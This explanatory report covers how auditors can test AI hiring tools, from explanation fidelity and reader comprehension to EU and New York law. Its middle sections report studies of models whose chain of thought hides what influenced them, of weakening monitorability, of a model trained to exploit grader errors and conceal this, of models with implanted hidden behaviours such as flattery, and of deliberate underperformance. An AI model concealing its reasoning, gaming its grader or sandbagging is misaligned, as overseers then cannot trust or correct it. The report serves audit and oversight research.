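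The auditor must still check that real applicants get the explanations she examined. She could take 200 letters that the employer has sent, enter the same applications into the copy of the system she audited, and compare the reasons. Methods such as LIME use random samples, so she should first run the copy twice to see how much its reasons vary. If the two runs differ for 4 applicants but the letters differ from the copy for 30, random sampling probably isn't the cause. The cause may be a forgotten update rather than deception, but either way her earlier results don't apply to the letters that applicants receive.

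### Does a language model report its real reasons?

The maker could replace its scoring model with a language model that reads each CV, reasons in writing and then gives a score. The written reasoning, called a chain of thought, looks like the explanation an auditor wants. Researchers usually test its faithfulness, another word for fidelity, by adding a hint to the model's input.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models began to favour A, and then gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. Later studies express the result as a rate:

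Acknowledgement rate = answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

To apply this to the ranking tool, the auditor could insert a two-year gap into 400 CVs. If 80 decisions change and the reasoning mentions the gap in 20 of those, the rate is 25 per cent. The auditor leaves the other 320 CVs out of the calculation, since nothing shows that the gap affected them.

In 2025, researchers found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others.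 The overall rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that gave a user's own opinion and 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency.

Young also describes an earlier experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An auditor who plants only one kind of hint could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how often a model acknowledges hints in general.

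The rate also depends on how the answers are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints given as a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, barely better than chance. A standard that required "at least 80 per cent acknowledgement" would also have to specify the classifier.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither. Somebody who saw only the answer could therefore have learned of the hint's influence in about a third of cases. The rejected applicant's letter corresponds to the final answer, so an auditor who has read the reasoning can't assume that the applicant will get the same reasons.

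Hints expose only one way that reasoning can mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways, each with its own test.

| What may be wrong | Test | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on a result first and finds reasons later | Plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it | Add a career gap |
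| The model needs to write something, but the words don't reflect what it computes | Shorten the reasoning or insert mistakes | Change "six years' experience" to "two" in the reasoning and see whether the score falls |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning | Have another model reword it and check that the score stays the same |

According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing methods don't suit language models' explanations, partly because the same question can produce a different answer and explanation on each run. Testing is still worthwhile, but this variation is a good reason to run each test many times.

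Some evidence is also encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Explanations helped for all 18 models, raising the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. With the best models, they corrected about a third of the observer's mistakes. The would-be supervisor could therefore learn something from a language model's explanation of her score, but it would be rash to pay for a first-aid course based on it.

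Training may help models describe their own behaviour more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of cases that were not in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in free text, the form used in a letter, gave mixed results.

### How much reasoning remains visible

All these tests assume that there is reasoning to read, which became less certain during 2026. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

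OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the change to better base models, because models that predict text better can work out more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI expects reasoning to get harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

On 2 December, Britain's AI Security Institute similarly reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

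Scoring a CV is surely easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A current model could probably do it without writing out any reasoning, so any reasoning it does write about an applicant may play no part in her score. Auditors of hiring tools should therefore give more weight to how the score changes when they alter the input than to the model's written reasoning.

Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked the companies' documentation in May, reports that OpenAI shows customers only summaries and that some Claude models omit the reasoning by default. The maker of the ranking tool is such a customer, so it might have nothing more to give an auditor. According to Davies and Bearman, several developers gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. A small firm that audits hiring software has less bargaining power than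 METR.

### Testing the audit

Planted causes can be used to test auditors as well as explanations. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the program that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams then had to work out what was odd about the model. Three succeeded, using the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

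This exercise tested more directly than most whether an audit yields insight. To pass, the teams had to work out a fact about the model that nobody had told them, rather than just confirm that documents existed.

Four teams and one model are a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent replaced the human auditors and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read the models' internal activity helped less. Average success was only 22.2 per cent on the models best trained to conceal the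 behaviour.

The scoring behind these rates was lenient, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A list of ten possible reasons for a rejection would not be convincing in an audit. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger model would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

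The order of the tools somewhat supports the auditor in the previous section who thinks queries are enough. Anthropic's exercise suggests they are not, as does another study from 2025, in which auditors with only query access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. How much access an audit needs seems to depend on what might be hidden in the system.

A similar trial for hiring tools would be cheap. An accreditation body could prepare ten copies of a ranking tool, six with a hidden penalty and four without, and send them to every firm that wants to audit such software. A firm that approved all ten would have missed all six penalties and shouldn't be auditing hiring tools, whatever its certificates and hours of training.

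### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin recommends using interpretable models, which would avoid most of this work. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This holds for surrogate models, though a single counterfactual can be perfectly accurate but incomplete.

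She also disputes that simple models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as age or years of experience. In one of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrests in data from Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

For the ranking tool, the readable alternative is a points table. It might start at 65 and deduct 18 points for a two-year gap and 6 for having six years' experience instead of ten. The would-be supervisor would still get 41. An applicant with only the gap would get 47 instead of the present tool's 49, and one with only the shorter experience would get 59 instead of 61, because the table ignores how the two features interact. But the letter could copy the largest deductions from the table, and an auditor could check it by hand.

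The maker could reasonably object that a points table can't score the text of a CV directly. Software, today probably a language model, would first have to read the CV and enter facts such as "gap: two years". The auditor and the applicant could then each check those facts against the CV. If the software mistook parental leave for a gap, the applicant could point out the error, which she can't do with a score of 41.

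Other objections are stronger. A 200-line table is not readable in practice, applicants might tailor their CVs to a published table, and competitors could copy it. A readable table can also be unfair. It would penalise career gaps as the present tool does, but openly, so applicants, the employer and the courts could argue about the penalty.

A general ban on models that people can't read would go too far, since nobody has a points table for recognising tumours in scans. But the maker of a model that scores job applicants should at least have to show what the added complexity improves. It could train a points table on the same data and report both models' results on the same test cases. If the maker keeps the simpler model, an auditor can retest the claim "We tried a simpler model and found it less fair", which the previous section gave as an example of a claim that rests on someone's word.

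## How can an auditor check that the intended readers understand?

Suppose the maker corrects its rejection letters, and the would-be supervisor now gets one that reads "Employment continuity −18, tenure −6, total 41." The letter exists, its statements are true, and the figures match what the tool computes. She may still think "employment continuity" means that she changed jobs too often, when it refers to her two-year gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's 2017 point that an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. The auditor already knows what the maker meant, so she can't tell by rereading the letter whether the applicant would understand it.

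Recruiters have to decide whether to rely on a score, applicants have to decide whether to challenge it, and investigators have to work out what the tool did on a particular day. IEEE 7001 grades transparency separately for such groups, and a test with one group reveals little about the others.

Investigators are the easiest readers to test. The auditor can give the logs and the technical file to an engineer who has never worked on the tool, and ask which model version scored the woman who applied to be a supervisor and whether a recruiter opened her file. The auditor already knows the answers from reconstructing that decision. Recruiters and applicants vary much more, so the auditor needs to test more of them and use a stricter method.

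### Tests for medicine leaflets and safety signs

EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine pack to reflect consultations with the intended patients, but does not specify a method. An annex to the European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) illustrates one, most of which would suit an AI audit.

The company, or a contractor, runs a small pilot and then interviews 20 people who can imagine needing the medicine. The group should include people who find written information difficult and may not include doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Everyone gets the leaflet exactly as the company will print it. The interviewer asks 12 to 15 questions, worded differently from the leaflet and in a different order. Readers have to find the information, put it in their own words and describe what they would do. The company revises the leaflet until a group of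 ten does well, then tests the final version on ten more people.

A leaflet passes if 90 per cent of readers can find the information and 90 per cent of those understand it. That is 81 per cent of all readers, which the Commission translates into 16 out of 20. At least 16 readers must find and understand the answer to each question, so good answers about storing the tablets can't make up for bad ones about an overdose. The company must send the authority the questions, the answers and each version of the leaflet it tested.

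The method is still in use. In Croatia, HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026) refer companies to the same guideline. In *User/readability testing*, the Hungarian medicines agency OGYÉI encourages companies to test additional safety materials with patients, healthcare professionals or both, which is a useful precedent for testing a guide with recruiters. Raynor (2013), in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, applied user testing to a summary of how the European Medicines Agency decided to approve a medicine. Because that summary explains a decision, it is closer to a rejection letter than a list of side effects is.

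ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) specifies a method for measuring how well a symbol, such as a safety sign, communicates its intended message. Participants say what they think the symbol means, and judges sort the answers into categories, including one for answers that give the opposite of the intended meaning. The American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, requires at least 85 per cent of answers to be correct for a symbol to pass, and allows no more than 5 per cent to be critical confusions, which are misreadings that could get someone hurt.

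A test for an AI system needs a similar limit on dangerous mistakes, such as believing that a candidate's score of 41 means a 41 per cent chance of doing the job well. A recruiter who believes this has no reason to ask about it, whereas one who can't find the section on incomplete CVs will probably ask a colleague.

### A protocol for the recruiters' guide

The auditor could adapt the leaflet test to the instructions for use that Article 13 of the AI Act requires. She recruits 20 people who screen applications for a living, from several employers, and excludes anyone who helped to build the tool or write its guide. Some should be new to the job, and some should have a different first language. All the participants get the current guide and a working copy of the tool, with the screens they would see at work.

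| Task | What each recruiter does | When the recruiter succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Find and explain | Finds, for example, how the tool treats incomplete CVs, and explains it in their own words | The answer matches the one the auditor wrote down beforehand |
| Predict | Says which application in each of ten pairs the tool will score higher | At least eight pairs are right |
| Spot errors | Checks eight scored applications, four of them with a planted error, such as parental leave that the tool has read as a gap | The recruiter flags at least three of the errors and at most one of the sound results |
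| Overrule | Decides in six cases whether to follow the ranking | At least five decisions match those of an expert panel |

The guide passes if at least 16 of the 20 recruiters succeed at each task, and at each question within the first task. No more than one recruiter may have a dangerous misunderstanding, such as the one about the 41 per cent chance. The auditor will need two sessions to cover the 12 questions and 24 cases.

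The limits in the last column allow for guessing. Someone who tosses a coin gets at least eight of ten pairs right about 5 per cent of the time. The third task includes sound results so that a recruiter can't pass by flagging everything. For the last task, the panel must agree on the right decision before the test, and the auditor should drop any case on which it doesn't. She should also give the same tasks to a few recruiters who haven't seen the guide. If they do just as well, she shouldn't attribute the results to the guide.

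The prediction task may also expose false statements. All 20 recruiters could find and correctly explain the old guide's false claim that the letters give the decisive factors. If the auditor then shows them the old letter about the missing first-aid certificate and asks whether adding the certificate would raise the score, they will say yes, but the tool will return 41 again. If all the readers give the same wrong answer, the auditor should suspect that they understood the guide and that the guide is wrong, whereas many different wrong answers probably mean that the text is unclear.

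### What 16 out of 20 can show

Sixteen successes among 20 readers is 80 per cent, but the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent, so the true share of recruiters who understand could be little more than half.

The chance of passing a question depends on the true share p of readers who can answer it:

Chance of passing = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

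Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k readers out of 20.

| True share of readers who can answer | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

A question that 30 per cent of readers get wrong therefore passes about one time in four. A maker that repeated the test five times with new readers and an unchanged guide would have a 74 per cent chance of passing that question at least once, so the auditor needs to see the results of every round. A good guide can also fail, because if 90 per cent of readers can answer each of 12 questions and the results are independent, the guide has only a 59 per cent chance of passing all 12.

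The Commission describes user testing as a development tool, and 20 readers are enough for that purpose. If six of the first ten misunderstand a sentence, the company should rewrite it, even though such a small sample gives a wide confidence interval. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (Tong, 2021) reports a similar process, in which 40 consumers tested medicine labels and 20 tested the revised ones.

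An auditor who certifies the result makes a stronger claim, so she needs to test more readers. With 80 successes among 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. If she can test only 20 recruiters and wants 95 per cent confidence that more than four in five understand, all 20 have to succeed.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Recruiters' answers about whether they found the guide clear and trust the tool would be poor evidence that they understand it, though much cheaper to collect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, another got explanations with no information in them, and a third got none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also distinguishes trust from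 reliance, and points out that people may rely on a system too much to avoid responsibility for a decision. A recruiter could distrust the ranking tool and still follow it because nobody will blame her for agreeing with it.

Auditors also can't replace the error task with the prediction task. In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its output. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

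Several newer studies also suggest that explanations make people agree with an AI system without helping them catch its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found in experiments with three datasets that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) examined explanations written by a language model. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. This analysis was exploratory, so another study should test whether the result holds.

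*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found that explanations slightly improved appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. However, participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore came from participants following good advice more often.

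An auditor should never accept a single figure for appropriate reliance. If the ranking tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, a recruiter who always agrees with it scores 90 per cent but misses all ten errors.

Some explanations do help people catch errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants mostly solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another study in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when the AI was wrong.

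These findings broadly suggest that people use an explanation to check a result if checking is quick, and otherwise tend to take the explanation as a sign that the system is reliable. "Employment continuity −18" gives a busy recruiter nothing to check. "Gap from March 2021 to March 2023, see page 2 of the CV" lets her turn to that page and find that the applicant was on parental leave.

Readers' preferences may be a poor guide to which design works best. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these interfaces reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. If the maker chose between two screens by asking recruiters which they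 preferred, it could easily pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

### What the law entitles applicants to

EU courts have begun to define what an explanation must achieve for the people affected by a decision. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay.

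In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the person give her view and contest the decision.

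A company also can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the right is effective, partly because so many decisions fall outside it. The would-be supervisor can probably rely on the ruling if the employer rejects everyone below the top twenty without looking at their files, but probably not if a recruiter really reviews her application.

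The AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human reviewer was involved, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

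It isn't clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with no later date for Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do have a later date, so an employer could argue that no hiring tool counts as high-risk before 2 December 2027.

How far the court's ruling applies to Article 86 is also unsettled. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the ruling does apply, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist so that people can act on what they learn. BEUC asks for guidelines saying that explanations should be good enough for a person to recognise a breach and complain to an authority. The argument is persuasive on the purpose of an explanation but weaker on the details,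 because Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision and the court was interpreting different words.

### Testing a letter against the court's measure

The auditor should check fidelity first, because the court requires an explanation of what the company actually did, and paying 20 people to read a false letter would be pointless. She then recruits 20 job seekers, including some who rarely deal with written documents. Each gets an application to treat as their own, a summary of the facts the tool read from it, and the rejection letter. In half the cases, the tool has misread something, such as parental leave.

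She asks each reader four things:

1. Which facts about you lowered the score?
2. What would have had to be different for you to get an interview?
3. What did the software do, and what did a person do?
4. If you wanted to object, what would you write to the employer?

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, treats understanding how a model works and why it reached a decision as a precondition for contesting that decision. The first three questions test that understanding, and the fourth tests whether readers can use it. A complaint handler who hasn't seen the letters reads the objections and marks whether each one identifies something the employer could check or reconsider. "You counted my parental leave as a gap" and "A gap doesn't show whether I can lead a shift" would pass, but "This is unfair" would not.

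The second question is harder than it looks for a tool that ranks people. "Without the gap, you would have scored 61" is true of the would-be supervisor, but she can't tell whether 61 would have been enough. She would have got an interview if the twentieth-highest score was 58, but not if it was 70. The letter therefore needs to give the lowest score that led to an interview, which the maker could add without revealing anything about the other applicants' files.

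Neither the Act nor the court specifies how many readers must understand, so a threshold of 16 out of 20 would be the auditor's own choice. The right also belongs to each person separately, so if the would-be supervisor can't understand her letter, it's no defense for the employer that 16 other people understood theirs. A good result is evidence that the letters are generally understandable, but the employer still needs someone who can explain a decision to an applicant who asks.

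### Cost, varied readers and teaching to the test

Makers will object that repeating the test after every update is too much work. Two 45-minute sessions with 20 recruiters take 30 hours, plus the time to recruit them, prepare the cases and mark the answers, and a small company may update its tool every month. One compromise would be to follow the rules for medicines, under which companies have to consult patients again after significant changes to a leaflet but can sometimes rely on tests of similar leaflets. The maker of the ranking tool could repeat the full test whenever it changes the guide, the screens or the way the letters give reasons. After other updates, it could run the old test cases through the new model. If the right answers have changed, the maker needs to test again, because recruiters who learned the old ones may now be wrong.

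Another objection is that there is no typical reader. A leaflet is the same for every patient, but each rejection letter is different, and a language model may write it in the applicant's own language. The auditor should test a random sample of real letters, with the names removed, instead of one the maker picked. The Commission normally accepts a leaflet test in one language, provided the company reviews the translations thoroughly. Nobody reviews a letter that software writes and sends within seconds, so the auditor should test letters in each of the main languages.

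A letter can also pass the test overall even though one group of readers doesn't understand it. Suppose 16 of 20 readers succeed, and the four who fail are the only ones with a different first language. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, but their results are a good reason to recruit 20 more readers from that group.

Finally, a maker that knows the questions can write its guide around them. It could print the 12 answers in bold on the first page and neglect the rest of the guide. The Commission's guideline forbids trivial questions and recommends wording that readers can't just match to the text, but this only partly helps when the maker writes the questions itself. An independent auditor can keep her questions secret and replace them after each audit. She should also recruit the readers, since the maker could otherwise send its most experienced customers.

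Teaching to the test is less of a problem for the prediction and error tasks if the auditor uses new applications each time. The maker can then prepare recruiters only by explaining how the tool treats applications.

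## Where has compliance on paper failed to give insight?

Comprehension tests give readers the document, so they don't test whether readers can find it. Job applicants in New York often can't find two documents that a city law requires from employers that use certain hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found the search frustrating.

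### New York's law on hiring tools

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and the notice must name the characteristics that the tool assesses. Neither has to explain an individual decision, so even if the documents were perfect, the would-be supervisor would not learn from them about the penalty for her employment gap.

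Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. (The students submitted no applications, so they missed any notices that employers send only to people who apply.)

The 95 per cent of these employers with no audit report on their websites did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers make that judgement themselves, and two with identical software can come to different answers. Of the 26 that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. When a website has no audit report, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool out of scope, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance";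 the main fault is the law's weak wording.

Some employers probably did break the law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum for fairness, but a rejected applicant could use bad published figures in a discrimination case under federal law, so a company's lawyers might well prefer to risk a city fine rather than publish them.

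### What the audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. The central figure in each is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. American agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so the law did reveal some possible discrimination.

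For a tool that gives scores, the audit instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 men and 500 women apply through the ranking tool, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.96. But the employer interviews only the top twenty, and if 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The auditor has followed the rules and calculated correctly, but the published ratio does not help a woman decide whether to apply.

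The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. A tool that favours one group for driving jobs and another for office jobs can then appear unbiased overall. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

Missing data cause more trouble. Suppose a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assuming that all of them belong to the group in question:

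Lowest selection rate = 90 ÷ (200 + 100) = 30%

Highest selection rate = (90 + 100) ÷ (200 + 100) = 63%

The true ratio could then lie between 0.60 and 1.27. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where the audits gave the number of these applicants, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under a deliberately extreme assumption about their make-up. If they had the same make-up as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28 per cent.

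When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results would reflect that function rather than the tool being audited.

Some of the faults were breaches of the law. For example, in 86 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. But they trace only a small part of the problems to non-compliance. Most arose in audits that followed the rules but didn't serve their purpose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

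### The city's own checks

DCWP missed apparent breaches of New York City's AI hiring law by employers. It reviewed the published audits of 32 companies between July 2023 and June 2025 and identified one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because DCWP relied on complaints, the comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department.

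The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. The demonstrations would matter most, because an official who watches a tool rank applicants could ask why the audit used the median.

DCWP has since grown stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who became commissioner this year, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But stricter enforcement can't fix a weak definition, and DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) plans no rule changes on hiring tools, only changes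 to consumer protection rules on hidden fees, subscriptions, funerals and tax preparers. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* does at least require a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Summaries of training data

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. The law lists a dozen items, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. But it requires only a "high-level summary", and developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

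*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the disclosures that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item, but none of the three disclosures was specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data and copyright, or to help anyone press for different training practices. One disclosure includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." This meets the law's requirement to state whether a developer uses synthetic data, but it doesn't reveal how much the developer uses or which model produced it.

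A novelist could read all three summaries and still not know whether a company trained on her books. The developers may well have complied with the law, but its wording is too weak to get her an answer. The AI company xAI has challenged the law, objecting that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to how it builds its models. A list detailed enough for the novelist would also interest xAI's competitors.

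The EU's template for its own training-content summary, published in July 2025, is more exact in places. For data gathered from the web, the developer must list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. An auditor with access to the crawling records could recompute that list. Smaller companies are allowed to list fewer domains. A small website probably falls into the other 90 per cent, so its owner will not find it on the list even if the developer copied every page.

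No one seems to have published a count of how many developers have completed the EU template properly. Counting would be difficult for the same reason as in New York, because a missing summary may be a breach or may not be due yet. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

### Model cards

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model, its uses and its limits. Google researchers introduced the idea in 2019. In *AI Model Cards* (2025), Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards for the most popular or most downloaded models in four online collections.

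| What the card covers | Cards out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Basic details of the model | 85 |
| Intended use | 69 |
| Training data | 39 |
| Limitations | 38 |
| Evaluation | 36 |
| Risks, including misuse | 34 |
| What the developer did to reduce the risks | 4 |
| A declaration that the model complies with regulations | 0 |

The five cards without basic details were mostly empty. Under "intended use", many developers explained how to run the model rather than what it was suitable for. A survey like this one can therefore count a heading as present even when the text below it covers something else. Google's cards for seven Gemini models gave less information than its cards for three Gemma models, and departed from the template Google had recommended.

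In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. They seem to write more readily about what they did than about what might go wrong.

Model cards are generally voluntary, so hardly any of this is non-compliance. The zero in the last row is also less damning than it looks, because the sample includes models such as GPT-2, which is years older than the AI Act, and the 2019 template has no section for legal compliance. The figures still matter for anyone who hopes to use existing cards as evidence under the Act. For example, the maker of the ranking tool might find a card for the language model that writes the tool's letters but learn nothing from it about that model's risks.

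### A score for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. It has 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory answer, and a company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses how much energy the final training run used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition.

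| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | How the researchers obtained the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | From public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | From reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | From companies' reports; the researchers gathered it themselves for six companies |

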